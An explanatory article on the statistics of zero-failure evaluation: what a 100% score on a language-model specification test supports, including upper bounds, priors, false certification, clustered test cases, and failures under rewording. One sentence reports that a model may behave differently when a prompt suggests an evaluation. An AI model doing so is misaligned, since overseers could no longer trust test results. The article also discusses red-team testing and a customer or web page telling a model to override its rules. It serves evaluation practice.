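# Does a language model's perfect score on one narrow task show that it follows specifications in general?

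## What is claimed when a model scores 100% on a specification-following test?

A language model is a computer program that produces text piece by piece, each time choosing a likely continuation. People who use one usually give it rules along with the question, such as staying under 200 words, recommending no doses, or checking a customer's identity before paying a refund. A specification is a written statement of what the model's output or conduct must satisfy, and it can be one line or many pages long. Adherence means meeting the specification in a given case. Developers and buyers measure adherence by running the model on a set of prompts and counting the responses that comply. Sometimes every response complies, which gives a score of 100%.

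Some readers take a perfect score on a specification-following test to mean only that the model handled a particular set of prompts correctly on the day of the test, while others take it to mean that the model follows instructions in general. Judging how far apart these interpretations are requires knowing what a test consists of and how many different requirements a specification can contain.

### The parts of a test

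A test case is a prompt and a rule for deciding whether the response passes. The grader that applies the rule can be a program, a person or another language model. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes the trade-offs. Programs are fast, cheap and reproducible, but they fail valid answers that don't match the expected pattern. Language models can grade free text, but their verdicts vary and need calibration against human ones. Human experts set the standard for quality, but they are slow and expensive.

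The harness is the software that supplies the model with prompts, tools, memory and retries during the test. Anthropic points out that evaluating "an agent" (a model that acts through tools) means evaluating the harness and the model together. The score therefore applies to that combination, and a buyer who puts the same model into different software gets a combination that this test did not cover.

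OpenAI's test of its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, illustrates these parts. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, assembled 596 prompts for 225 clauses of the document. Each prompt comes with a rubric, a short note on what compliance means in that scenario. The grader, a language model, reads the document, the conversation and the rubric, and scores the response from 1 to 7. It does this five times, and a median of 6 or 7 counts as a pass. There are fewer than three prompts per clause on average, so a perfect score on any single clause would rest on a handful of conversations. Guo and Wolfe call the view the test gives "low-resolution".

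### Why one prompt can get two answers

To choose each token (a word or part of a word), a model computes a probability for every candidate, and the software then usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that the draw is random when a setting called temperature is above zero, and that at zero the software should always pick the most likely token. One different token early on can change everything after it, so a model that has to reply in a fixed format may start with that format on one run and fail on the next by starting with a friendly sentence.

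Setting the temperature to zero does not fully remove this variation, and Anthropic's documentation warns that identical inputs may still produce different outputs. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, quoted in Willison (2025), attributes this to servers processing many users' requests in batches whose size changes with the load. The batch size slightly alters the rounding in the arithmetic, which is enough to change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. According to *GYROval* (2026), the lab obtained 80 different completions in 1,000 runs at temperature zero, and 1,000 identical ones after it removed the dependence on batch size. *M-GATE* (2026) treats the problem as less serious because the remaining variation is in the few items where the model finds two options almost equally likely. That may hold for short answers, but the same paper notes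 that reasoning models are affected more, because an early difference can grow over a long chain of text.

Real Python reports that certain reasoning models reject any temperature but the default, so some testers cannot choose the setting. In practice, then, a pass is one draw from the responses the model might have given.

### Six types of specification

A specification type is the kind of requirement a specification makes. The six types below differ mainly in what the grader has to look at.

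Format requirements are the easiest to check. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) ask models to draft documents under many small constraints. One task requires a section on the ice hockey world championships to contain the word "tournament" at least three times, which a program can count. The same section must also explore what the championships mean to the sport worldwide, a content requirement that takes judgment to check. Goldstein and colleagues use a language model as the judge. Its F1 score against human annotators was 0.73, where 1 would be complete agreement, so a perfect score on judged content would include a good deal of the judge's error.

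A safety boundary defines what the model must not do. *SpecAlign* (2026) gives the example of a rule that forbids medical advice. In *Reasoning over Boundaries*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) separate safety rules from rules about helpful behaviour. This separation is useful because a model that refuses every request follows all the safety rules without being helpful.

Ordered procedures and company policies govern what a model does over several steps. In an example from Anthropic, a support agent has to verify a customer's identity, issue a refund of no more than 100, and send a confirmation. The grader inspects the agent's tool calls and the final state of the records, since an agent can say it issued a refund without issuing one. Specifications of this type can also vary in wording. *FASTRIC* (2025) presents the same quiz procedure at four levels of explicitness, from a loose sentence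 to numbered steps that include a wait after the question.

Priority matters when two instructions conflict. In one of Guo and Wolfe's cases, a developer tells the model to answer only with a single haiku, and the user then asks for three to choose from. The compliant response is one haiku. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes resolving such conflicts from ordinary instruction following, which is judged only by whether the response satisfies a given instruction. A tester also has to rule out that the model was unable to do the task. *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) therefore includes a reference condition without the contradicting instruction and measures how much performance drops when that instruction is added.

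Formal notation expresses the requirement with exact syntax and meaning. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) give models specifications in languages such as Dafny and Lean and ask for code that a machine can prove meets them. Temporal logic, described in *SCP-NL2TL* (2026), has operators for "always", "eventually" and "until", so "no refund until an identity check" can be written as a formula with only one meaning.

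The boundaries between these types are rough, and real prompts mix them. *Prompts in the Wild* (2026), an analysis of prompts that programmers had written into their code, sorts the instructions into 42 kinds, including output format, required content, conditional instructions and error handling. A single company policy can easily contain all six types.

### Type and domain are separate

A domain is the subject area or setting in which a specification applies. Zhang and colleagues built their test around five domains (biochemical procedures, children's stories, coding, health education and travel planning) and wrote about ten safety rules and ten behavioural rules for each. The content of the safety rules differs between domains. Because a rule's type (safety or behavioural) and its domain vary independently, the two can form a grid. The entries here are invented.

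| Type | Customer support | Travel planning | Health education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Reply in JSON with three named fields | One table row per day | At most 150 words |
| Content | Explain why the parcel is late | Suit each stop to small children | Explain the causes in plain words |
| Safety boundary | Reveal no other customer's data | Suggest no closed mountain routes | Give no diagnosis |
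| Procedure or policy | Check identity, then refund up to the limit | Confirm dates, then hold seats, then take payment | Ask for age, then symptoms, then inform |
| Priority | Keep the refund rule when a customer says to ignore it | Keep the budget cap when a web page says to exceed it | Keep the ban on doses when the user insists |
| Formal notation | Formula: no refund until identity check | Formula: cost always within budget | Formula: eventually refer to a doctor |

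Each cell combines one specification type with one domain. Three domains and six types already give 18 cells, and a narrow test covers one.

### An invented example: 100 replies in JSON

Suppose a company wants to turn customers' messages into database entries. It asks a model to reply in JSON, a structured text format that other programs can read, with exactly three fields: "name", "order_number" and "problem". A tester writes ten templates, which are messages with blanks, such as a complaint about a late parcel. Filling each template with ten different pairs of name and order number gives 100 test cases, and the model passes them all. The example is invented, but the set-up is ordinary.

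The grader in the example is a program that checks whether the reply parses as JSON and fits the schema, the list of fields and their types. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) uses the same checks for its pass rate. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) describes two ways real replies go wrong, with a sentence of prose before the JSON or formatting marks around it. Neither the parsing check nor the schema check tests whether the order number is correct, so a reply with three wrong values would pass the invented test. *The Structured Output Benchmark* measures correct values separately.

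The harness matters here too. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) describes software that masks every token that would break the schema, so the model cannot produce malformed JSON even if it otherwise would. We assume for now that the tester used no such software and requested JSON only in the prompt.

### Seven claims, from weakest to strongest

Here are the claims that someone might draw from the 100 passes, each with the evidence that it needs.

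1. The model passed these 100 cases. This needs a sound grader and good records. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, advises evaluators to keep the full logs along with the model version and settings, and to validate automated scoring against human judgement on a representative sample.

2. The model would pass the same 100 cases again. The tester has to run identical prompts several times under identical settings and report how often every run succeeds. The usual measure is pass^k, the share of tasks that the model completes in all of k runs. Anthropic's illustration is an agent with a 75% chance of success per run, which has only about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) keeps this kind of instability apart from sensitivity to changed inputs: a conclusion can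 shift when the only difference is which sample the tester happened to draw.

3. The model would pass new cases of the same kind. Somebody first has to say what the kind is, for instance all messages to this company's support desk. NIST's *New Report*, from the US standards institute, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which concerns the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which concerns the wider population of similar questions. The uncertainty about generalized accuracy is larger, because the test contains only a selection of that population. The claim needs cases drawn from the stated population, including messages that fit none of the ten templates, and a calculation of how high the failure rate could still be, such as the 95% upper bound. Ten variants of one template may also carry much less information than ten unrelated messages.

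4. The model would pass reworded cases. The evidence here is a set of cousin prompts, which express nearly the same request with small changes of wording, number or context. "Return JSON with these fields" might become "give me the three fields as a JSON object". A robotics paper, *Text-to-3D Policy* (2026), is unusually clear about stopping short of this claim. Its test specifications are new, but training and test instructions share the same sentence templates, and the paper says that it measures generalization to unseen specifications and not to paraphrased language.

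5. The model would meet other types of specification. This takes cases from other rows of the grid, and mostly other graders as well, since a program that validates JSON cannot tell whether a reply leaked another customer's data.

6. The model would adhere in other domains. Here the tester keeps the request for JSON and changes the material to travel bookings or patients' questions. Success across domains with one type would leave the other types untested, and the reverse is equally true. Someone who wants to claim both needs cases from cells that differ from the original in both respects.

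7. The model would adhere in actual use. The tester needs the operational profile, meaning the frequencies with which different kinds of case occur in practice, and has to sample or weight cases accordingly. Guo and Wolfe caution against taking their absolute scores too seriously because they lack such weights. The harness should be the one that the company will deploy. NAAIMES adds that a model may behave differently when something in the prompt suggests an evaluation, so part of the evidence has to come from real traffic.

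The claims are ordered by how broad they are, but the broader ones do not strictly imply the narrower ones. A model might fail one of the 100 cases on a second run and still have a tiny failure rate in actual use, if messages like that one are rare. It might also pass the same 100 prompts every time and fail on the first customer who writes in a way the tester did not think of.

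## How high can the failure rate be after a perfect score?

The model in the JSON example passed all 100 cases. A company that plans to use it wants to know its failure rate, which is the probability that it fails a case drawn from a stated population, such as all the messages that reach the support desk in a year. A perfect score limits how high that rate can plausibly be, though the rate may still be above zero. The simplest calculation of the limit assumes that the tester drew the cases at random from the population and that each result is independent of the others, although neither assumption is true of the ten templates.

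### From n passes to an upper bound

If the model's failure rate is p, it passes one case with probability 1 − p and n independent cases with probability (1 − p)^n.

If the failure rate p were 10%, a run of 100 passes would happen about once in 38,000 tests, so a tester who sees one can reject that value. If p were 1%, the same run would happen in 37% of tests, so 1% remains plausible. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a run without failures would happen in 5% of tests. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for p gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 2.95% for n = 100.

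The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. The equation then reduces to np ≈ 3, or p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Cases passed, with no failures | 95% upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.58% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 0.14% |

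Lowering the bound from 3% to 0.3% takes ten times as many cases. The 5% is a convention, and some reports use a two-sided interval with 2.5% at each end, which raises the bound for 100 passes to 3.6%. It helps to check which interval each report uses before comparing two perfect scores.

Doctors faced this problem long before anyone tested language models. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) takes the rule from a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* The rule may be older, since the drug safety article *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975 and calls its origin unknown. Eypasch applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gall bladder. None reported a major blood vessel injury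 that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper bounds on the rate of such injuries still ranged from 0.4% to 12% across the studies, and Eypasch thought it premature to recommend such an operation based on a single study.

### Why the usual margin of error fails

Most introductory courses teach the interval as the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 × √(observed rate × (1 − observed rate) / n). When the observed rate is zero, everything under the root is zero, so the interval is 0% ± 0% whether the model passed ten times or ten thousand. This happens because the formula estimates uncertainty from the variation in the results, and a run without failures has no variation. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997), from a journal of emergency medicine, warns that the common approximate methods cannot be applied when no adverse events occur.

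The formula also works poorly when the observed failure rate is just above zero. One failure in 100 cases gives an interval from about −1% to 3%, but a failure rate can't be negative, and the exact 95% upper bound is 4.7%.

### The Bayesian answer

The bound describes how rarely a model with a high failure rate would get a perfect score. It isn't the probability that this model has a low failure rate. To get that probability, an analyst has to state how plausible each failure rate was before the test (the prior) and then update the prior with the results.

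Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, work through the simplest choice, a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible before the test. After n passes, the probability that the failure rate exceeds x is (1 − x)^(n+1). The analyst can be 95% sure that the rate is below about 3/(n + 1), which is 2.9% for the JSON test. The probability that the model fails the next case is the mean of the distribution, 1/(n + 2), or just under 1%.

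The 2.9% is close to the earlier 3.0%, but I would not read much into the agreement, since a uniform prior is a strange thing to believe.

The uniform prior gives half its weight to failure rates above 50%, which few people would expect of a model that a company has shortlisted. Other priors meant to express ignorance give different results when there are no failures. The Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight near 0 and 100%, gives a 95% upper bound of 1.9% on the failure rate after 100 passes.

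Winkler and colleagues therefore recommend a prior based on what is already known. In their example, 167 patients receive a new contrast agent for X-rays and none has a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%. But the old agent caused such reactions in 0.15% of patients, and a prior centred on that figure lowers the 95% point to 0.11%. For a language model, the prior could come from the measured failure rates of earlier versions. An optimistic prior makes the estimate too optimistic, though, so a buyer has reason to ask for the rule-of-three bound as well.

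The same paper warns against using the upper bound in further calculations. One author's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her estimated chance of having the disorder was 1.8% using the rule-of-three bound as the false-positive rate, and 5.3% using the mean of an informed distribution. The cautious assumption about the test made the positive result look less serious. A company that uses a language model to flag policy violations could make the same mistake.

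### A fixed exam and future problems

Suppose a model solves all 30 problems on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for secondary-school students. That score covers the whole exam, so the only uncertainty about the model's performance on AIME 2025 is whether it would give the same answers on a second run.

To predict how the model will do on future problems of this kind, we can treat the 30 problems as a sample, which gives an upper bound of 9.5% on the failure rate. At that rate, a new set of 30 would contain about three wrong answers on average. Under the uniform prior, the model has a 31/61, or about 51%, chance of also solving every problem in a new set of 30. Both figures assume that the 2025 problems were drawn at random from all such problems, which is a generous assumption because a committee chose them.

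If a company has only 100 old messages to convert into database entries and checks every output, it doesn't need a bound on the failure rate, because it already knows the result for every message.

### False certification

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, instead fixes the true failure rate and computes how often a model with that rate would get a perfect score. Kaur calls this the false-certification probability. The failures in the paper are harmful outputs, but the arithmetic is the same for a missing JSON field.

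| True failure rate | 250 cases | 520 cases | 2,100 cases | 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 cases. A model that fails once in 1,000 cases would pass all 520 in 59.4% of such tests. At a support desk that receives 10,000 messages a day, that model would produce about ten bad entries daily. A tester needs 2,995 cases to bring the chance of wrongly certifying this model below 5%, and 29,956 cases for a model that fails once in 10,000.

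These percentages do not mean that a model with a perfect score has a 59.4% chance of failing once in 1,000 cases, because that conclusion would again require a prior.

Kaur does not conclude that a perfect score is worthless. A perfect score on 520 cases is about 14 times as likely from a model that fails once in 200 cases as from one that fails once in 100, so it is good evidence for the lower rate. But it is only 1.3 times as likely from a model that fails once in 2,000 cases as from one that fails once in 1,000, so it is very weak evidence for the lower of those two rates.

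The number of cases should also depend on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who starts from even odds between two possible failure rates. That regulator needs 915 cases without a failure to favour a rate of 1 in 200 over 1 in 100 strongly enough, and 9,204 to favour 1 in 2,000 over 1 in 1,000 as strongly.

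### Choosing after the results are in

The bound assumes that the tester chose the model, the pass mark and the number of cases beforehand. Suppose that 28 models, each with a true failure rate of 3%, take a 100-case test. Each has a 4.8% chance of a perfect score, so if their results are independent, there is a 74% chance that at least one will get a perfect score. Someone who sees only a model with a perfect score and applies the formula will wrongly put its failure rate below 2.95%. A simple correction is to divide the 5% by the number of candidates, which raises the bound for the chosen model to 6.1%. The same applies to a developer who tries 28 wordings of a prompt and reports the best.

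*AusClinBench* (2026), a test of language models against Australian clinical policy, acknowledges this problem with its own 28 scores. The leading model, GPT-6 Astra Pro, passed 127 of 137 items (92.7%, with an interval from 87.1% to 96.0%), and its score is more likely than any other to be high by luck. The benchmark's developers had also raised the pass mark from 90% to 95% after seeing the results of an earlier version. The change did not affect the verdict, which is undecided under either mark because the interval includes both. But the developers set no maximum number of items, and checking the verdict each time they add items would increase the chance of a wrong verdict.

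A tester can choose the threshold that makes the score perfect. Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024) do this openly in *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers*, using software that estimates shoppers' ages. They set the age threshold just above the highest estimate for any minor, so the software catches every minor in the test, and they measure how many adults it would clear. They note that choosing the threshold after the test can make reliability look better than fixing it in advance would.

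Such a threshold was fragile in their own data. When they enlarged the set of minors from 60 photographs to 1,550, the share of adults that one network cleared fell from 50.7% to 5.4%, because the added photographs required a higher threshold. The threshold that was perfect on 60 photographs would have missed at least one minor in the larger set. If the photographs are independent, the expected failure rate at a threshold chosen this way is 1/(n + 1), or 1.6% for 60 photographs. The 95% bound still holds when the threshold is chosen this way, by a known result about the largest of n observations, but it does not hold after a free search among models or prompts.

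*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) reports that the usual rule for setting thresholds, which offers no guarantee, exceeded its intended limit in 147 of 190 evaluations. A more cautious rule cut mean violation rates from 29–48% to 1.5–2.7%, but with 51 to 165 fewer decisions per 1,000.

### When the cases resemble each other

The ten cases from each template in the JSON test are not independent. If the model handles the complaint about a late parcel once, it will probably handle it again with another name and order number.

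The correlation r measures how alike the results within a template are. It is 0 if two results from the same template are no more alike than two from different templates, and 1 if all ten cases always pass or fail together. If each template has m cases, the variance of the total score is larger than with independent cases by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r, called the design effect, because each case is correlated with m − 1 others. Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent cases that would provide as much information.

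| Correlation r | Design effect | Effective sample size | Bound from effective sample size | Bound from beta-binomial model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 53 | 5.5% | 4.2% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 18 | 15.2% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 25.9% | 25.9% |

Kaur notes that putting an effective sample size into the zero-failure formula is only a rule of thumb, since the design effect concerns variances. The better method is a beta-binomial model, in which every template has its own failure rate. In this example, the two methods give the same bounds at the ends of the range: 3.0% if the 100 cases are independent and 25.9% if the ten templates are the real units. They differ in between. Even the 25.9% bound holds only if the templates are a random sample of the messages customers send, but the tester in the example made them up.

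An analyst cannot tell from a run without failures where in this range the test lies. Estimating r means comparing the variation between templates with the variation within them. After 100 passes, every case has the same result, so both variations are zero and their ratio is undefined. Fitting a beta-binomial model does not help either, because with a failure rate of zero it predicts 100 passes whatever the value of r, and the data therefore fit every value equally well.

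In Kaur's reporting template, evaluators give r as "estimated from the run, or an upper bound". After a perfect score, they can only give the upper bound, because the run has no failures from which to estimate r. They could instead estimate r from a test that did produce failures, such as a weaker model's run on the same templates, but this assumes that both models' failures cluster in the same way. Without such a test, the cautious choice is r = 1.

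Repeated runs of one prompt form a cluster too. A test in Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which Kaur discusses, used 328 prompts with five responses to each. Four prompts produced at least one response that counted as harmful, which gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. The card does not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers cannot calculate the rate per response, which is what users experience. One of the four prompts disrupted the model in about half of its samples. When failures concentrate on a few inputs like this, more runs of other prompts do little to find them. The right unit to count depends on the claim, and for a claim about new domains it is the domain.

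### 604 passes in a study of engineering models

LaVoie, Andujar Lugo and colleagues (2026) report a perfect score and a bound on the failure rate in *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement*. They asked language models to turn plain-language descriptions into SysMLv2, a formal language in which engineers describe the parts of a system and their connections. An output passed if SysIDE, a checking program that engineers use, found no errors in it.

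On the first attempt, 309 of 604 outputs (51%) passed. The researchers then sent the checker's error messages back to the model, asked for a corrected version, and repeated this until the checker found no errors. All 604 outputs eventually passed. Using the zero-failure formula with n = 604, the researchers conclude with 95% confidence that the true success rate is at least 99.51%.

The 604 cases are 151 prompts, each given to four models. The four results on a prompt are probably not independent, because a description that is hard for one model may well be hard for the others. If each prompt counts as one case, n is 151 and the upper bound on the failure rate is 2.0%. The same bound applies to any single model, since each passed all 151 prompts. For the four models together, the bound is between 0.5% and 2.0%, depending on how strongly the results on a prompt are correlated. A buyer will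 normally use one model, and the four differed at the first attempt, when Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 83% of the prompts and the other three passed between 39% and 42%.

The stopping rule matters more than the choice of n. The loop ends only when the checker accepts the output, so a finished run cannot be a failure. The bound limits how often a run would never produce an accepted output. How good the result looks before acceptance depends on how many rounds of repair the tester allows.

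| Rounds of repair allowed | Share of the 604 cases accepted |
|---|---|
| 0 | 51.2% |
| 1 | 84.4% |
| 2 | 94.4% |
| 3 | 98.2% |
| 4 | 99.7% |
| 7 | 100% |

When an error survived a round, the usual reason was that the model had not changed the lines that the checker had flagged.

This result is useful to an engineer who will run the same loop with the same checker on similar descriptions. It gives little evidence of whether the models follow the rules of SysMLv2 when simply asked to; the 51% is the relevant figure for that. LaVoie and colleagues state that they apply the bound only to prompts like those in their benchmark, and that they did not evaluate whether an accepted output describes the intended system. A checker can also be wrong or too narrow, and the formula assumes its verdicts are correct.

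### Why the bound stops at the tested population

All these bounds concern the population from which the tester drew the cases. Kaur gives a short proof that they imply nothing about any other population unless an assumption links the two.

Suppose some messages occur in actual use but not in the population the test cases are drawn from, such as messages with two order numbers. Model X never fails, while model Y fails on all of these messages and on nothing else. Both models pass every test case, however many the tester runs, so any valid upper bound calculated from the results has to hold for both. Y's failure rate in actual use equals the share of messages there that are of the untested kind, which could be close to 100%. The test results contain no information about that share, so they cannot rule out any failure rate in use.

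The argument hardly changes if A is rare in Q rather than absent. If one message in 10,000 from Q belongs to A, a test with 100 cases has a 99% chance of containing none from A.

Test prompts do differ from the prompts models receive in ordinary use. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, with 9,089 real user queries. On two measures of text similarity, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 and 0.19 when compared with one another, but 0.057 and 0.055 when compared with the real queries. Because the real queries came from ordinary use, the comparison does not show how much the benchmarks differ from real attacks.

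To link the test to actual use, a tester can assume that no kind of message is more than c times as common in use as in the test. The failure rate in use is then at most c times the failure rate in the test. With c = 5, the 3.0% bound for 100 independent cases becomes about 15%. If the test leaves out a kind of message, no value of c is large enough, and the tester has to assume that the model treats the missing messages like the tested ones. This second assumption is about the model's behaviour, so the tester has to check it by running the model again on changed inputs.

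## Can a model that passes a task fail on slight variations of it?

In the JSON test, the ten cases from each template differ only in the customer's name and the order number. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that such details sometimes affect whether a model passes, though the tester presumably expects them not to. A model can answer thousands of instances of a problem correctly and still fail repeatedly when one number takes a particular value. Rewording the request, adding an instruction or lengthening the input can also turn a pass into a failure, but the size of the effect varies greatly between models.

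### One value can account for most of the failures

In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) took nine word problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic problems that good models solve almost without error. They replaced the names, objects and numbers with blanks, then filled the blanks in different ways to make about 100,000 versions of each problem. In one template, the model has to work out how many blue golf balls a juggler has from the total number of balls, the fraction that are golf balls, and the fraction of the golf balls that are blue.

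The researchers, at Carnegie Mellon University, tested three small models from 2024 and 2025. They collected several answers for each instance and took the most common one (majority voting), counting ties as failures. Voting removes most accidental errors, so the remaining failures are mainly on inputs that the model repeatedly gets wrong. In each of the following cases, one value accounts for more than four fifths of these failures.

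| Model | Problem | Value | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Sugar and water in a given ratio | One cup of water in the ratio | 86% |
| gpt-oss-20b, low reasoning effort | Blue golf balls | 2/7 of the golf balls are blue | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Fruit harvested in a year | A field of 35 units | 81% |

The errors behind these figures have little in common. The gpt-oss model calculated 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24. Qwen converted the cup of water into teaspoons, which the problem does not ask for, and Gemini got 35 × 43 wrong. Changing the names, drinks and places made almost no difference.

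The golf ball template allows 31 fractions in that position, so 2/7 appears in about 3% of instances. If 2/7 accounts for 82% of the failures, an instance with it is about 140 times as likely to fail as one with another fraction. The model still gets roughly 99% of the 2/7 instances right, because its failure rate on the whole template is about 0.05% or less. A test of 100 random instances would contain 2/7 about three times, and the model would get a perfect score on roughly 95% of such tests.

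Models that look equally good on an ordinary test can differ in how often they fail. On a problem about the lengths of fish, with 16 answers per vote, gpt-oss-20b failed 0.0254% of instances and Qwen failed 0.0614%, or 2.4 times as many. Both models were more than 99.9% accurate and would usually pass a test of 100 random instances.

That ranking holds only for the fish problem. On a problem about placing eggs on trays, Qwen had no failures with 16 answers per vote, while gpt-oss-20b failed 0.16% of instances. On a problem about dice odds, Qwen's failure rate was 7.2%. These are all short arithmetic problems in plain English, and a tester could easily have treated them as one kind of task.

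### Estimating a failure rate that is too small to count

Random sampling requires many test cases when failures are this rare. If p is the failure rate and ε is the acceptable standard error, a tester needs about p/ε² cases. For a failure rate of 0.001% and a standard error one tenth of that, the tester needs 10 million. Kim and colleagues reduce the number with the cross-entropy method, which samples more heavily where failures occur and then corrects for the uneven sampling.

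1. Draw a batch of instances in which every value of every blank is equally likely, and run the model on them.
2. Keep only the instances that the model failed.
3. Count how often each value occurs among these failures, and move the sampling probabilities a tenth of the way towards those frequencies.
4. Draw a new batch with the new probabilities and repeat, for ten rounds in total. From the second round on, the counts need weights, because the batch is no longer uniform.
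5. Mix the resulting probabilities with the original uniform ones, so that no value drops out altogether.
6. Draw the final sample. Weight each failure by its probability under uniform sampling divided by its probability under the new sampling. The weighted failures, divided by the number of instances, estimate the failure rate under uniform sampling.

An invented example shows why the weights are needed. Suppose the model fails 1% of golf ball problems with 2/7 and 0.01% of the others, for an overall failure rate of 0.042%. A uniform sample of 1,000 instances would contain 0.42 failures on average, so most samples would contain none. If half of the instances use 2/7 under the new sampling, the sample will contain about five failures with 2/7. Each counts as 2/31 of a failure, because the fraction came up with probability 1/2 instead of 1/31. A failure with any other fraction counts as 60/31.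 The weighted total still averages 0.42, but its variance is half as large, so half as many instances give the same precision.

If instances without 2/7 never failed, the same sampling would need about one-fifteenth as many instances as uniform sampling. The method helps most when failures are highly concentrated. The largest reduction in the study was 156-fold, for Gemini on the fruit problem with 16 answers per vote. With four answers per vote, which leaves more accidental failures in the results, the reduction for the same model and problem was about 1.1-fold. No other pairing of model and problem had a reduction of more than about 17-fold.

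These savings come from a simulation. Kim and colleagues stored between 16 and 40 answers for each instance and drew the votes from them, because generating fresh answers for every draw would have cost too much. The factor of 156 is the saving a tester might expect when starting without stored answers. It is probably somewhat optimistic, since the reported savings use the batch sizes that turned out best. They also count each instance as one inference, however many answers go into the vote.

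The stored answers matter most where the model never failed. Nine model-problem pairs had no failures in about 100,000 instances, and Kim and colleagues give an upper limit of 0.00053% for their failure rates. That limit assumes a million independent cases without a failure, at a stricter confidence level than 95%. But the million cases were drawn from stored answers to about 100,000 instances, so they are not independent, and the true limit should be higher.

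The method can't improve on uniform sampling in those pairings, because it updates its probabilities only when a round produces failures. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies events as rare as one in a billion and describes the same weakness in a related method, which often finds no input that triggers the rarest events and so estimates their probability as zero. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) monitor the model's internal activations as it writes, instead of learning a sampling distribution, and devote more of the budget to unfinished answers that seem likely to end in a failure.

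### Ten versions of one request

The arithmetic templates test whether an answer is correct. The closest equivalent for instruction following is IFEval++, which Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*. It adds cousin prompts to IFEval, a widely used benchmark of 541 prompts with constraints that a program can check, such as word limits, JSON replies or a ban on commas.

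In a pilot experiment, they took 48 prompts and varied the word limit from 50 to 800 in steps of ten, asking for "at least", "at most" or "around" that many words. The results of Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025, jumped up and down between neighbouring limits. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" words made many of the prompts fail, even though any response that meets the first limit also meets the second. Presumably the changed digit led the model to write different responses, some of which were too long. The results were least stable when the prompts asked for "around" a number of words.

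For the full benchmark, Dong and colleagues changed each prompt in three ways. One original prompt asks for a blog post of at least 400 words about sleeping well.

- Rephrasing keeps the requirement and changes the wording, for example to "a blog-style article" that "should be at least 400 words long".
- A distractor is an additional instruction that is compatible with the original one, such as separating the paragraphs with a blank line. The grader ignores it and checks only the original constraint.
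- Reconfiguration changes the constraint or the task itself, for instance to "around 450 words". The grader's settings change with it.

Each item has ten prompts, the original plus three of each kind. One language model wrote the new prompts, and another screened them for mistakes. In a trial, the screening caught 2,997 of 3,000 deliberately flawed prompts. The main measure, reliable@10, is the share of items for which the tested model passes all ten prompts.

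Dong and colleagues tested 46 models. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored highest on both the original prompts (95.9%) and reliable@10 (78.4%), a relative fall of 18.3%. The very small Qwen3-0.6B had the largest fall, 61.8%. Some models ranked differently on the two measures. Gemma-3-IT-27B, for example, was 17th among the open models on the original prompts and 7th on reliable@10.

Rephrasing caused the fewest failures. GPT-5 passed the original and all three rephrased prompts for 90.4% of items, compared with 88.7% for reconfiguration and 86.5% for distractors.

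The type of constraint made a larger difference. When the prompt asked for a title in a certain format, GPT-5 passed all ten versions of 97.3% of the items. For JSON replies, it passed 88.8% of the individual prompts but all ten versions of only 52.9% of the items (9 out of 17). With so few items the figure is imprecise, but it suggests that following one JSON instruction is weak evidence that a model will follow others.

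### 78% where independent failures would give 66%

GPT-5 passed all ten versions of 78.4% of the items. If it passed each version with probability 0.959, independently of the others, the expected figure would be 0.959^10, or 66%. If it always passed either all ten versions of an item or none, the figure would be 95.9%.

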